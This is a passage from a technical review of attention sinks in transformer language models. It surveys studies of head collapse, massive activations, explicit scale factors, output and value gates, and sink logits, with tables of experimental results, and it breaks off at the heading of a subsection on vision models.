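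In Llama 3.1 8B, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-Next, some heads were highly active while many had very low scores. Fu and colleagues call this head collapse, by analogy with mixture-of-experts models, which can learn to rely on a few of their experts. They treat each head as an expert and its factor as the router. The analogy is loose, because a mixture-of-experts router selects a few experts and skips the rest, while a transformer computes every head. A higher factor for one head also doesn't lower the factors of the others.

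The imbalance was greater in larger models from the Llama, Qwen and gpt-oss families. Barbero and colleagues found a similar trend when they counted the heads in Llama 3.1 that gave the beginning-of-text marker more than 80% of their attention on average, which corresponds to an average factor below 0.2. These heads made up 46% of all heads in the model with 8 billion parameters, 73% in the one with 70 billion and 78% in the one with 405 billion.

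Fu and colleagues tracked how the imbalance develops while training models with 0.6 to 2 billion parameters. They measured it by dividing the standard deviation of the activity scores in each layer by their mean. The imbalance grew during training and then levelled off. It grew fastest in gated models and most slowly in ordinary ones, which first have to learn both a short value vector and a high weight on the first token.

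In the 2-billion-parameter models, mostly the same heads were active on every dataset, so part of the scaling may not depend on context. If a head's factor is always about 0.05, multiplying its value matrix by 0.05 would have the same effect.

An average cannot distinguish such a head from one that is rarely needed. A head with a factor of 1 at one token in 50 and 0.02 everywhere else averages only 0.04. The apostrophe head would probably score low on any ordinary text, yet its output depends strongly on context. To determine how much of the scaling is fixed, one would have to measure how much each head's factor varies from token to token. The activity scores do not capture this variation.

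A training experiment by Fu and colleagues suggests that some of the inactivity is avoidable. They added a penalty for unequal activity among the heads in a layer. The average score on ten benchmarks rose in all nine combinations of model size and attention type, by 0.15 to 1.40 points. The heads' activity also became more even and varied more between datasets. Only one run was reported per combination, so the smallest gains could be chance, but the gains across all nine are evidence that inactive heads are partly unused capacity.

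The same penalty had an unintended effect when they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an already trained model. The active heads stayed active, and nearly all the others rose to similar levels of activity. Exempting the most active heads in each layer from the penalty avoided this and raised the model's average on six reasoning tests to 76.0, compared with 74.3 for ordinary fine-tuning.

### Reading attention maps

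An attention map shows Aⱼ, the product of 1 − A_sink and Ãⱼ, which are easier to interpret separately. The first is how much of the mixture the head adds, and the second is token j's share of the mixture. In the starting case of the worked example, a map would show three faint cells with weights of 0.11, 0.04 and 0.02. Dividing these weights by 1 − A_sink shows a clear preference for the first token. But if 1 − A_sink is 0.001, even a sharp preference is little evidence of what the model uses.

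The scaling factor has to account for every token that absorbs weight but contributes little. According to Fu and colleagues, the first token in DeepSeek-V4 still receives substantial attention even though the model has a sink logit, so the factor is 1 minus the combined weight on the first token and the sink. They suggest identifying such tokens by their high attention weight and short value vectors. High weight alone is not enough, because punctuation marks can also receive it while passing on information they have collected from the preceding text.

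Even the correct factor does not determine alone how much a head adds, because the output's length also depends on ō. A head with little weight on the first token can still add almost nothing if its other value vectors are short or cancel out. To test how much this matters, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, compared 12 ways of identifying inactive heads in 14 models. They set the selected heads' outputs to zero separately for each prompt and measured accuracy on MMLU.

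Selecting heads by their average weight on the first token made it possible to remove 4.6% of heads on average while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original. Using the best of the other measures for each model raised this to 12.2%. The most reliable measure was the average length of a head's output vector relative to those of other heads in its layer. It raised the share removed from 8.6% to 17.1% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.4% to 8.3% in OLMo-2 7B.

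First-token weight was also an unstable measure across datasets. To label 15% of the heads in an OLMo-2 model as inactive, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues had to set the threshold at 0.08 on MMLU but 0.27 on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. The difference may partly reflect the effect of prompt length on the scaling factor, because the MMLU prompts included five worked examples and the PIQA prompts included none. When the team instead measured the length of a head's output vector, the threshold stayed between 0.44 and 0.47 of the layer's average on all three datasets they tried.

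## An experiment separating fixed bias, context-dependent bias and context-dependent scale

The output of a head with a dominant token contains a bias, A_sink v_sink, as well as the scale factor 1 − A_sink. An and colleagues trained five versions of GPT-2 to test whether the outliers in trained models act as a fixed bias, a context-dependent bias or a context-dependent scale factor.

### The evidence for a fixed bias

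The first hypothesis comes from Sun, Chen and colleagues, who found that massive activations hardly vary between texts. In Llama 2 13B, the largest one averaged −1,278 over 100 texts, with a standard deviation of 15. When they set the massive activations to zero in the output of layer 4, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 4.88 to 5,729, and average accuracy on five tests fell from 71.9% to 37.5%. Zeroing the same number of ordinary activations did no harm. Setting the massive activations to their average values left perplexity at 4.88. Llama 2 7B showed the same pattern.

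They also split the attention output in Llama 2 7B into the contribution from the dominant tokens and the contribution from all the others. The dominant tokens contributed nearly the same vector at every query position. Within each layer, this vector was also very similar across four short prompts. Sun, Chen and colleagues compare it to the constant b in a linear layer y = Wx + b. On their account, the model stores this constant in tokens it can overwrite with little loss. Full stops carry little meaning, and the first token is the only one present for every prediction.

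They extended the argument to vision transformers with registers, which are extra learned tokens that the model processes alongside the image patches. In models of four sizes, they replaced every register's vector in every layer with its average over 10,000 images. Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image classification test, changed by at most 0.2 percentage points.

Owen and colleagues repeated the two interventions on massive activations in 17 language models. Setting the activations to their averages did almost no harm in any of them, but the effect of setting them to zero varied widely. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5 to 26 million in Mistral-7B and from 11 to 110 in Falcon-7B, but changed by at most 0.5% in GPT-2, Phi-2 and OPT-6.7B. Massive activations thus generally seem to be nearly constant, but only some models depend on them.

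### Why these interventions cannot separate bias from scale

A massive activation affects a token's key as well as its value vector. If the activation is constant, the key is nearly constant too, but the token's attention weight still depends on the query and on the other keys. Setting the activations to their averages therefore preserves both the bias and the context-dependent scale factor.

Setting them to zero disrupts both. Suppose a dominant token has 95% of a head's attention and loses nearly all of it because its key no longer matches the queries. The weights on the other tokens then rise about twentyfold. This rise is a more likely cause of the collapse in Llama 2 than the loss of a short value vector, though the intervention does not separate the two effects.

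The nearly constant contribution from dominant tokens doesn't rule out a context-dependent scale either, because the bias can stay almost the same while the scale factor changes severalfold. The same is true of the registers, since a token with constant key and value vectors can still receive a varying share of the attention.

### The other two hypotheses

The second hypothesis is that outlier tokens may act as a bias that adapts to the input. An and colleagues base this on the share of attention these tokens receive in Llama 2 7B, which ranges from 20% to 95% across heads and tokens. This is weak evidence, because their plot shows differences between heads and layers, and each head's share could still be the same in every text.

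The third hypothesis is the scaling account from the previous section. An and colleagues base it on the short value vectors of outlier tokens.

### Five versions of GPT-2

To separate the hypotheses, An and colleagues gave four of their five models an explicit bias, an explicit scale factor or both. Three of the models have extra learned parameters in each head, either a value vector v′ alone or a key k′ as well. Let o be the head's ordinary softmax output over the real tokens, and let B be the weight that k′ would receive if it competed with the real keys:

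B = exp(q·k′/√d) / (exp(q·k′/√d) + Σₘ exp(zₘ))

The paper writes some of the variants as matrix products, but they simplify to the forms in this table. The last column gives the approximate size of the largest activations, going by the scales of the paper's plots.

| Variant | Head's output | Explicit scale factor | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Default | o | none | 1,000 |
| (b) Fixed bias | o + v′ | none | 800 |
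| (c) Context-dependent bias | o + B v′ | none | 700 |
| (d) Key and value bias inside softmax | (1 − B) o + B v′ | 1 − B | 200 |
| (e) Context-dependent scale | S_c(x) o | S_c(x) | 140 |

Variants (b) and (c) can add a multiple of v′ to the real tokens' contribution, o, but cannot shrink o itself. The added vector cancels o only if the two point in opposite directions. For example, v′ = (−2, −1) cancels an output of (2, 1) in variant (b), but it turns an output of (−1, 3) into (−3, 2). In variant (d), k′ competes with the real keys for attention, so a high B shrinks o whatever its direction. With B = 0.9 and v′ = 0, the two outputs become (0.2, 0.1) and (−0.1, 0.3). Variant (e) can do the same with S_c(x) = 0.1.

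Only (d) and (e) prevented the outliers. Comparing (c) and (d) is most informative, because both add the term B v′ and differ only in the factor 1 − B. An and colleagues conclude that the outliers act as context-dependent scale factors, and that neither fixed nor context-dependent bias explains them.

An and colleagues trained each of the five models for 50,000 steps on about 2 billion tokens, using the default settings of nanoGPT, an open-source reimplementation of GPT-2. They also trained a 120-million-parameter version of TinyLlama, a small model with the Llama design, using variant (e), and again found no outliers. This suggests that the result does not depend on details of GPT-2. However, they did not report a standard TinyLlama of that size for comparison or test the bias variants in TinyLlama.

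### What the scale factor probably looks like

The paper describes S_c(x) only as a learnable factor that depends on the input. The README for its code, reproduced by the software index Ecosyste.ms (2025), gives no formula either. The parameter counts narrow down the possibilities, because adding S_c(x) increased the model's parameter count from 123.59 to 123.70 million.

GPT-2 has 12 layers, each with 12 heads, and its vectors have 768 entries. A linear layer that computes one number per head from a token's vector needs 768 × 12 = 9,216 weights, or 110,592 over 12 layers, which matches the increase. A single factor per layer would add about 9,000 weights, and a separate factor for every entry of the heads' outputs would add about 7 million. S_c(x) is therefore probably one number per head and token, much like the gates Bondarenko and colleagues used. The count does not show whether a sigmoid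 keeps S_c(x) between 0 and 1.

If this is right, S_c(x) differs from the factor that a dominant token provides, σ(LSE − s), which depends directly on how well the other keys match the query. S_c(x) depends only on the attending token's vector, so it can reflect the context only through what earlier layers have added to that vector. In the first layer, it can depend only on the token and its position. Variant (e) thus removed the outliers without exactly reproducing the original scale factor.

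### Compression and training speed

An and colleagues compared the default model with variant (e) on WikiText2, a set of Wikipedia articles, before and after two kinds of compression. The table gives perplexity.

| Model | Uncompressed | 8-bit weights | Half the weights removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 27.24 | 93.44 | 7,235.68 |
| Context-dependent scale | 26.95 | 29.22 | 39.47 |

The 8-bit method sets its range by the largest weight in magnitude. If that weight is 2, the steps are about 0.016 apart, and every weight below about 0.008 in magnitude rounds to zero. A few very large weights can therefore make many small ones round to zero. The test rounds only the weights, so it is mainly evidence that the scaled model has fewer extreme weights. Rounding the activations as well would test directly whether smaller activations help.

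The pruning method removes the half of the weights closest to zero. This can do great damage when activations are very uneven, because a small weight has a large effect when it multiplies a large input. After normalisation, one entry in a vector of 768 can be as large as 27. A weight of 0.01 on that entry contributes 0.27, more than a weight of 0.1 on an entry of ordinary size, but pruning removes the smaller weight first. This may explain why the default model failed so badly, though An and colleagues did not test this explanation.

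The scaled model's loss also fell faster early in training, but the two models ended with similar validation losses. Their uncompressed perplexities differ by only about 1%, which could be chance variation between two runs, but the differences after compression are far too large to be explained that way.

### What the experiment establishes

The experiment is good evidence that, in small models, an explicit scale factor can replace whatever the outliers do. This is weaker than An and colleagues' conclusion that the outliers' function in the original model was scaling. A new component can make an old one unnecessary without doing exactly the same job, or it could remove some condition that the old one needed in order to form.

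Other results suggest that the disappearance of outliers does not reliably show what function they served. Two experiments described earlier greatly reduced massive activations without adding a scale factor, one by weakening some gradients and the other by changing the normalisation. In both cases many heads still had sinks, so the models could still scale their outputs through a dominant token.

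The plots of the five variants cover activations and not attention weights, so Qiu and colleagues go beyond the plots when they summarise the experiment as showing that gating reduces attention outliers. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) reports that a strong sink on the first token can form without large activation outliers. The heads in variant (e) could therefore still have given much of their weight to the first token.

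The experiment also lacks a variant with a constant scale factor. The value matrix could absorb such a factor, so it would not let a head do anything new, and the outliers would probably remain. But constant factors can change training, as they did when Gu and colleagues made the attention weights sum to 0.1. Comparing variant (e) with a constant-factor model would show how much of its effect depends on context.

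Using GPT-2 is another limitation. Owen and colleagues found that zeroing the massive activations in a trained GPT-2 barely changes its perplexity, although later layers may partly restore the activations. Models that collapse without them, such as Llama 2 7B, would be a more demanding test of what the activations are for.

An and colleagues trained one model per variant, so the smaller differences among (a), (b) and (c) may be due to chance. The contrast between activations of 700 or more and 200 or less is probably too large for that. The models are also very small by current standards, with about 124 million parameters and 2 billion training tokens. Later studies have tested explicit gates in much larger models.

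### The 2024 bias remedy also supplies a scale

Sun, Chen and colleagues had already trained a GPT-2 model with variant (d), which they called explicit attention biases. They reasoned that if models use massive activations to create a bias, a learned key and value in each head should make the activations unnecessary. The massive activations disappeared, and the validation score was the same as the standard model's. The learned keys received most of the attention, even in the first layer.

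They took this as support for the bias account, but variant (d) also multiplies the real tokens' contribution by 1 − B, which was often small because most of the attention went to the learned keys. The result therefore fits the scaling account at least as well.

They also trained a model that adds a learned vector to each head's output, which is variant (b). If a fixed bias were enough, this should have removed the massive activations, but they remained, which favours scaling over a fixed bias. An and colleagues later got the same result and added variant (c), which rules out the possibility that a bias would be enough if it varied with context.

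Another of the alternatives is harder to reconcile with An and colleagues' conclusion. Sun, Chen and colleagues set both k′ and v′ to zero, which gives Miller's plus-one softmax. This multiplies a head's ordinary output by

Σₘ exp(zₘ) / (1 + Σₘ exp(zₘ)) = σ(LSE)

which is a context-dependent scale factor with no bias at all. Yet the massive activations remained. Simply having such a factor is therefore not enough to prevent them.

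The results probably differ because a head can use the factor more easily in some designs than in others. With a learned key, a query can reduce the head's output by matching k′, without changing any other logit, whereas with the plus-one softmax it must make all the real logits strongly negative. It may be easier for many heads to keep using a dominant token. However, the plus-one softmax almost eliminated the extreme activations in the Llama model that Luo and colleagues converted to attention residuals, so the outcome also depends on the model or the training.

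Two other models from the 2024 study also had massive activations. One was trained with a learned sink token at the start of every text. This gives heads a dedicated token to attend to, but its key and value are still computed from the residual stream with the same matrices as every other token's. In variant (d), k′ and v′ are separate parameters, so producing them doesn't require a large activation.

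The other model added an extra entry to every query and key, with learned values that depend only on position. This adds q′ᵢk′ⱼ/√d to the logit between positions i and j, so a head can favour the first token without relying on the feed-forward blocks. But this term does not give that token a short value vector. The massive activations may have remained because they also help to shorten that vector, or because the gradients at the dominant token still favoured them.

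Variant (d) does not always work either. Owen and colleagues tested it by training GPT-2 on 50 billion tokens and a Llama-style model with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion. They describe it as specific to certain models and ineffective in some cases. It worked in their tests when they combined it with a method that rescales the weights to control their variance. An explicit scale factor can thus prevent massive activations in some models, but not every form of it works generally.

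### Testing a trained model directly

Retraining with a new component shows what a model can do without. To find out how an existing model uses its dominant tokens, researchers would have to change the bias and the scale separately in that model. The exact formula makes this possible:

o = A_sink v_sink + (1 − A_sink) ō

One intervention would replace the first term with its average over many texts and leave the second unchanged. If the model's predictions stayed the same, any variation in the bias would be unimportant. Fu and colleagues ran a similar test in Qwen3-8B, removing the bias completely by setting the first token's value vector to zero. This had a negligible effect in heads with a strong sink.

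The complementary intervention would keep the first term and replace 1 − A_sink with each head's average. This average would have to be computed separately for each position, because the factor also depends on how many tokens the query can attend to. A head that is fully on at one token in 50 and off elsewhere would then add about 2% of its full contribution everywhere. If predictions became much worse, the model must have been using the variation in scale. An and colleagues did not run this test, which would bear directly on their claim that the scale factor depends on context.

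## What explicit gates do to dominant tokens in larger models

An and colleagues tested an explicit scale factor only in very small models and did not compare it with a constant factor. Two studies make that comparison in models with 7 and 15 billion parameters. Weight on a dominant token can scale each head separately, vary with the query and bring a head's output close to zero. If the scaling account is right, a gate that can do all three should make dominant tokens unnecessary, and a gate that lacks any of these abilities should leave at least some in place.

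### Which gates remove the sink

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, compared over 30 variants of gated attention. Their most effective gate multiplies a head's output o, entry by entry, by numbers between 0 and 1 that a linear layer computes from the current token's normalised vector x:

o′ = σ(Wx) ⊙ o

A simpler version of the gate computes one number per head, like the early gate of Bondarenko and colleagues. The main models used a mixture of experts and had 15 billion parameters, 2.54 billion of them active for each token. Each was trained on 400 billion tokens with a context length of 4,096. Sun, Canziani and colleagues tried similar gates in their 7-billion-parameter models.

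The table compares the gates that both teams tested. It shows the first token's average share of attention for the 15-billion-parameter models and the sink ratio for the 7-billion-parameter models.

| Gate on the heads' output | First-token attention, 15B (%) | Largest activation, 15B | Sink ratio, 7B (%) | Largest activation, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7 | 1,053 | 46.0 | 3,818 |
| One value per entry | 4.8 | 94 | 4.5 | 202 |
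| One value per head | 7.3 | 98 | 6.4 | 186 |
| Shared by all heads | 30.1 | 286 | 31.2 | 316 |
| Same for every token | 36.4 | 471 | 42.2 | 1,922 |

The percentages measure different things, so their close match is partly a coincidence, but both teams found the same ranking. The activations are not directly comparable either, because the 15B figures are averages of each layer's maximum.

The last row is the control that An and colleagues lacked. A learned gate that stays the same for every token leaves most of the sinks in place, so the factor has to depend on context. Extra parameters do not explain the difference between the other gates. In the 15B model, the shared gate leaves a strong sink despite adding 201 million parameters, as many as the entry-by-entry gate, while the per-head gate removes most of the sink with only 1.6 million.

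The gate must also be able to take values near zero to stop the first token from dominating attention. Qiu, Wang and colleagues trained a version whose gate values could not fall below 0.5, so the gate could at most halve a head's output. The first token still received 45.1% of the attention.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues also computed gates from fixed information about the current token. A gate based on the token's position left a sink ratio of 41.1%, and one based on its original embedding, which identifies the token but not its context, left 31.1%. Some heads may therefore switch off based on the current token alone, but most of the sinks seem to depend on context. The paper states that per-entry and per-head gates eliminate sinks entirely, but about 5% of heads still had a sink.

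Even a suitable gate removes the sink only if it learns to close during training. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, trained models with about one million parameters on a retrieval task. First-token attention averaged 31.6% without a gate and 26.1% with one, a small difference given that individual runs without a gate ranged from 8.9% to 45.5%. The gates had stayed mostly open, with an average value of 0.686, compared with 0.116 in the 15B model.

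The same study found that the sink depended on where the model had to make predictions. When the loss covered only the final answer instead of every position, first-token attention fell from 31.6% to 4.9%, with retrieval accuracy almost unchanged. This fits the zero-update explanation, because training does not push a head to suppress its output at positions that hardly affect the loss.

### What the gate replaces, and what it adds

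If the gate serves the same function as the sink, the heads should add about as much to the residual stream as they do in the standard model. Qiu, Wang and colleagues measured the mean absolute value of the entries in the heads' outputs. In the gated model it was 0.71 before the gate and 0.05 after it, close to the standard model's value. The gated model thus produces large outputs and then shrinks them, whereas the standard model keeps its outputs small through the attention weights. The scaling account predicts these similar averages, although they do not show that the same heads switch off at the same tokens.

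Gating also lowered perplexity from 6.03 to 5.76, but this is not good evidence that sinks harm a model, because the gate that could not fall below 0.5 kept the sink and still achieved about half of the improvement. Normalising each head's output, which adds almost no parameters, lowered perplexity to 5.85. Qiu, Wang and colleagues attribute part of the benefit to nonlinearity. Without it, a head's value and output matrices combine into a single linear map of limited rank. A nonlinear step between them lets the head compute functions that this map cannot.

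The gate also made training more stable. In 48-layer models with 1.7 billion parameters, doubling the learning rate to 0.008 raised perplexity from 7.42 to 9.20 without the gate, but only from 7.29 to 7.33 with it. In a longer run at the higher rate, only the standard model diverged. Clipping the blocks' outputs at 100 or 300 did not fix the instability, so large values in the residual stream are probably not its only cause.

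### Why a gate on value vectors leaves a sink

Qiu, Wang and colleagues also placed the gate on the value vectors. This reduced the largest activation in the 15B model to 125, almost as low as with the best output gates, but the first token still received 29.7% of the attention. Unlike an output gate, a value gate depends on the token that a head attends to, so it has the same setting for every query.

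In *Abstention and Noise Filtering*, Richard Wang proves a lemma that separates the two effects of such a gate. Let gⱼ be the gate on token j's value vector, and let Zᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼgⱼ. If Zᵢ is positive, multiplying and dividing by it gives

Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ gⱼ vⱼ = Zᵢ Σⱼ Ãᵢⱼ vⱼ, with Ãᵢⱼ = Aᵢⱼ gⱼ / Zᵢ

The new weights Ãᵢⱼ add up to 1, so a value gate reweights the tokens and multiplies the result by a scale factor, Zᵢ. With attention weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and gates of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.5, Zᵢ is 0.38 and the new weights are 0.16, 0.71 and 0.13.

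The scale factor depends on the query only through the attention weights. A head must therefore still put its weight on a token with a closed gate to output almost nothing for one query while keeping useful tokens available to others. This token still acts as a sink, but the gate means its value vector no longer has to be short.

Wang's measurements in models with 124 million parameters fit this. The first token received 6.0% of the attention in the standard model and 7.1% in a model with value gates. In the standard model, its value vector was 0.42 times as long as those of later tokens. In the gated model, it was 1.16 times as long, and the gate suppressed it instead.

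### How much of the gain comes from adding nothing

Wang then gave each function its own mechanism. A sink logit lets a head add nothing, and a value gate lets it weaken a value vector based on the vector's contents. Wang calls these functions abstention and noise filtering, respectively. The gate is σ(w·vⱼ + b), with w and b learned separately for each head.

The models follow the GPT-2 design and have 10 to 350 million parameters, excluding embeddings. Wang trained them on 0.2 to 5.8 billion tokens of web text, running each version three times with the same starting seeds and data order across versions. The upper rows of the table show how much each version reduced the loss, with standard errors.

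| | 10M | 50M | 124M | 350M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sink logit | 0.0185 ± 0.0033 | 0.0068 ± 0.0003 | 0.0052 ± 0.0025 | 0.0103 ± 0.0084 |
| Value gate | 0.0113 ± 0.0029 | 0.0094 ± 0.0011 | 0.0091 ± 0.0011 | – |
| Both | 0.0221 ± 0.0029 | 0.0133 ± 0.0018 | 0.0106 ± 0.0022 | 0.0193 ± 0.0057 |
| Extra gain from adding the gate to the sink logit | 0.0036 ± 0.0008 | 0.0065 ± 0.0016 | 0.0054 ± 0.0012 | 0.0089 ± 0.0027 |
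| Extra gain as a share of "Both" | 16% | 49% | 51% | 46% |
| Weight on no token, sink logit alone | 12% | 27% | 31% | 54% |

All the gains are small, since a reduction of 0.02 in loss lowers perplexity by 2%. From 10 to 124 million parameters, the benefit of the sink logit shrank even though heads gave it more weight. Wang attributes this to larger standard models getting better at reproducing its effect with the first token. In standard models, that token's share of attention rose from 6% at 124 million parameters to 11% at 350 million, and the relative length of its value vector fell from 0.42 to 0.36. At both sizes, a sink logit almost entirely removed the first token's extra attention and the shortening of its value vector.

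Wang concludes that filtering grows from a minor part of the gain to about half. The average of 46% at 350 million parameters is uncertain, because the gate's share of the combined gain varied widely across the three runs, at about 90%, 11% and 81%. It varied because the sink logit helped a great deal in one run and hardly at all in the others.

The extra gain includes any benefit from the scale factor Zᵢ, so it cannot be attributed to filtering alone. Wang does count this factor as filtering, because the value vectors determine the gates. In a control experiment, Wang removed the scale factor and used a related gate, based on the length of each value vector, only to reweight the tokens. Training left this gate almost fully open, and reweighting alone did not measurably improve the loss. The extra gain is therefore best understood as whatever a value gate provides beyond a sink logit, including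 some scaling.

A noise test gives more direct evidence of filtering. Wang added value vectors from unrelated text to the shortest quarter of each head's value vectors. At a moderate noise level, this raised the loss of the standard 124-million-parameter model by 0.110, compared with 0.021 with a sink logit and 0.042 with the length-based gate. The model with the sink logit gave the corrupted tokens 20% of its attention weight, compared with 36% in the standard model. The gated model gave them 44%, but its loss still rose much less than the standard model's, so its gate must have removed part of the noise. At twice that noise level, the gated model did worse than the standard one because the added noise made the vectors long enough to pass the gate.

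On ordinary text, token identity explained about four fifths of the variation in gate values. The gates mainly weakened newlines, punctuation and words such as "the" and "and".

### Scaling combined with an even average

*Affine-Scaled Attention* (Bae, Park and colleagues) changes the attention weights themselves:

A′ᵢⱼ = αᵢ Aᵢⱼ + (ᾱ − αᵢ) / N

Here αᵢ lies between 0 and 1 and comes from the current token's vector, ᾱ is a running average of α, and N is the number of keys. The paper presents this as a way to relax the sum-to-one rule, but the new weights' total can vary with αᵢ only for queries that see fewer than N keys. For a query that can see all N keys, they always sum to ᾱ.

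The formula can be read as a mixture of ordinary attention and an even average of the value vectors. When αᵢ is close to zero, the head outputs ᾱ times the even average. That average often has a small norm, so the head can keep its output small without relying on a dominant token.

Bae and colleagues trained models with 0.5, 1 and 3 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens, using larger models as teachers. In the plots for the 1-billion-parameter model, explicit gating reduced the first token's weight more than a sink logit did. The table gives results for the 3-billion-parameter model, including its average score on six commonsense tests.

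| Attention | Perplexity on web text | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 44.9 | 60.8 |
| Sink logit | 48.5 | 61.6 |
| Output gate | 44.6 | 61.6 |
| Affine-scaled | 40.8 | 62.4 |
| Affine-scaled with output gate | 42.7 | 63.1 |

The combination had the highest accuracy but not the lowest perplexity, and the paper gives only one result per setting. Bae and colleagues did not test ordinary pretraining, so training with teachers may also have affected the comparison.

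### Gates also weaken gradients

A gate can reduce massive activations even without changing the attention weights. In *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, Kim, Shin and Park derive the gradient at the value vector of a token s. If δₜ is the gradient at the gated output for query t, and gₜ is that query's gate, the gradient is

Σₜ Aₜₛ (gₜ ⊙ δₜ)

The gate therefore shrinks both each query's output and its contribution to the gradient. If a token receives a total attention weight of 990 from all queries and every gate is 0.1, the upper limit on the gradient is the same as for an ungated token with a total weight of 99.

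Kim, Shin and Park trained models using the Pythia-410M architecture, with and without output gates. The gates reduced first-token attention from 8.4% to 1.3% and the largest activation from 320 to 67. The gradient at the first token's value vector fell from 25 to 6 times the average for other tokens. Part of this drop comes from the lower attention weight. To isolate the gate's effect, the researchers held the attention weights and incoming gradients fixed in a gated Qwen model with about a billion parameters and recalculated the gradient without the gate. The gate alone made the gradient much smaller in all layers.

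This supports the earlier explanation that massive activations grow because they protect dominant tokens from large gradients. It may also explain why value gates reduce these activations much more than they reduce sinks. A closed value gate blocks most of the gradient to the first token's value vector, even when many queries attend to that token.

The paper's spectral analysis examines the patterns that sinks create across the outputs of many tokens. The gates mostly caused overall shrinkage, reducing patterns closely aligned with the sink about as much as other patterns, to between 4% and 5% of their original strength. After the researchers standardised each entry, 74% of the sink-aligned variance remained, compared with 95% for the other patterns. This gap almost disappeared when they replaced the gate values with their average, so it comes from differences among the gate values.

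### Gates and sink logits in released models

Several released models now have one of these mechanisms. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, MiMo-V2-Flash and DeepSeek-V4 use sink logits, and Qwen3-Next uses output gates. Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, also has gates. According to Rizwan and colleagues, 69 of its 93 layers use linear attention and the other 24 use gated softmax attention.

Sink logits are especially useful in layers where each token attends only to a window of recent tokens, because most queries there cannot attend to the first token. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a large improvement from sink logits in models that mix such layers with full-attention layers. With sink logits, these models matched or surpassed models that used full attention throughout.

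Wang found that in the windowed layers of gpt-oss-20b, the first token received only 0.3% of the attention weight that did not go to the sink logit. But in six of the twelve full-attention layers, it received 9% to 17% of that remaining weight. Its value vector in those six layers was at least as long as those of other tokens, so it was probably contributing content and not just absorbing weight.

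*MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that a sink logit absorbed much of the attention in some heads, while the first token remained dominant in others. Perplexity did not consistently improve, and the developers left the sink logit out of the final design.

Output gates also help in models that pass the residual stream through the same layers several times. *LT2* (2026) reports that the first-token sink grew with each pass, and that a gate on each head suppressed this growth and slightly improved performance.

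### Long contexts, up to a million tokens

Qwen's researchers tested how well a standard model and a gated model, both trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, handle long contexts. They first trained both on a further 80 billion tokens at a context length of 32,000. They then extended the context to 128,000 without further training, using YaRN, which changes how the models encode position. The table gives both models' scores on RULER.

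| Context length | Standard | Gated | Standard with YaRN | Gated with YaRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 88.9 | 90.6 | 82.9 | 88.1 |
| 32,000 | 79.5 | 79.8 | 37.9 | 72.9 |
| 64,000 | – | – | 37.5 | 66.6 |
| 128,000 | – | – | 31.7 | 58.8 |

Before the extension, the gate made almost no difference at 32,000 tokens, so the sink did little harm within the training length. YaRN then halved the standard model's score at that same length, so the change in position encoding must have caused the drop, not the length of the text. Qiu, Wang and colleagues suggest that a sink depends on a precise pattern of logits that YaRN disturbs, whereas a gate depends only on the current token's vector, but they acknowledge that they have no rigorous explanation.

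Gates and sink logits may behave differently at a million tokens. The scale factor from a sink logit, σ(LSE − s), rises with the number of tokens. If the other logits keep the same distribution, a factor of 0.1 at 1,000 tokens becomes 0.99 at a million, so the sink barely shrinks the output. An output gate does not depend directly on length, and a sliding window avoids the problem by limiting the number of keys. The problem may be milder in practice, because an even average over a million value vectors can itself have a very small norm.

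No published measurement settles the question. Rizwan and colleagues point out that the report on Kimi K3 gives benchmark scores for contexts of up to a million tokens but no measurements of sinks, while the measurements for gated attention stop at 128,000 tokens. Their own models read at most 768 tokens. They have set criteria in advance for testing Kimi K3's released weights. They will count the sink as removed if the first token receives less than 5% of the attention at every length, and as still present if it receives more than 20% at any length.

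## Dominant tokens that do something other than scaling

An attention map shows how much weight a token receives, but not what it adds to the head's output. In the scaling account, the dominant token has a short value vector, so attending to it shrinks the output. If the value vector instead has ordinary length, the same weight adds nearly the same large vector to every token that attends to it. Fesser and colleagues call this a broadcast and distinguish it from a zero update.

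Both cases follow from the exact formula for a head's output, o = A_sink v_sink + (1 − A_sink) ō, where ō is the attention-weighted average of the other tokens' value vectors. Suppose A_sink is 0.95 and ō has length 1. The other tokens contribute a vector of length 0.05, whatever v_sink is. The dominant token contributes a vector of length 0.019 if v_sink has length 0.02, and of length 0.95 if v_sink has length 1. A broadcast sink therefore scales down the other tokens as much as a sink with a near-zero value vector does, but it moves the output towards v_sink instead of towards zero.

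### Two toy tasks

Fesser and colleagues trained small models on sequences of 32 random tokens to study each computation separately. In the zero-update task, a variant of their earlier experiment, a head must add nothing to tokens on one side of a fixed plane and update those on the other.

After training, tokens that needed no update gave 99.3% of their attention to the first token, while the others gave it 1.2%. The first token's value vector, measured after the output matrix, had a length of 0.063, compared with 7.87 for ordinary tokens. Setting this vector to zero left the error at 0.019. Replacing it with an ordinary token's value vector raised the error to 0.500, and blocking attention to the first token raised it to 0.144. The attention to the first token would have produced a large update if that token's value vector had not been so short.

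Sinks formed fastest when about half the tokens needed no update, but they still formed when such tokens were much rarer or more common. They formed even when the head had to output a scaled-down copy of a token instead of zero, so a dominant token is useful for partial scaling as well as for switching a head off.

In the broadcast task, a two-layer model must add the same message to every token:

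yᵢ = xᵢ + R xₛ

Here R is a fixed rotation and s is the token with the largest component along a fixed direction, so its position changes from sequence to sequence. In the model that Fesser and colleagues tested, both layers gave more than 90% of their attention to this source token, but only the second layer carried the message directly. When they replaced the source's value vector in that layer with that of the source token in another sequence, the model broadcast the other sequence's message, and the error relative to that message fell from 1.91 to 0.23. The same swap in the first layer reduced the error only to 1.87. The first layer was still necessary, since zeroing the source's value vector there ruined the output.

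### Telling the two apart in a trained vision model

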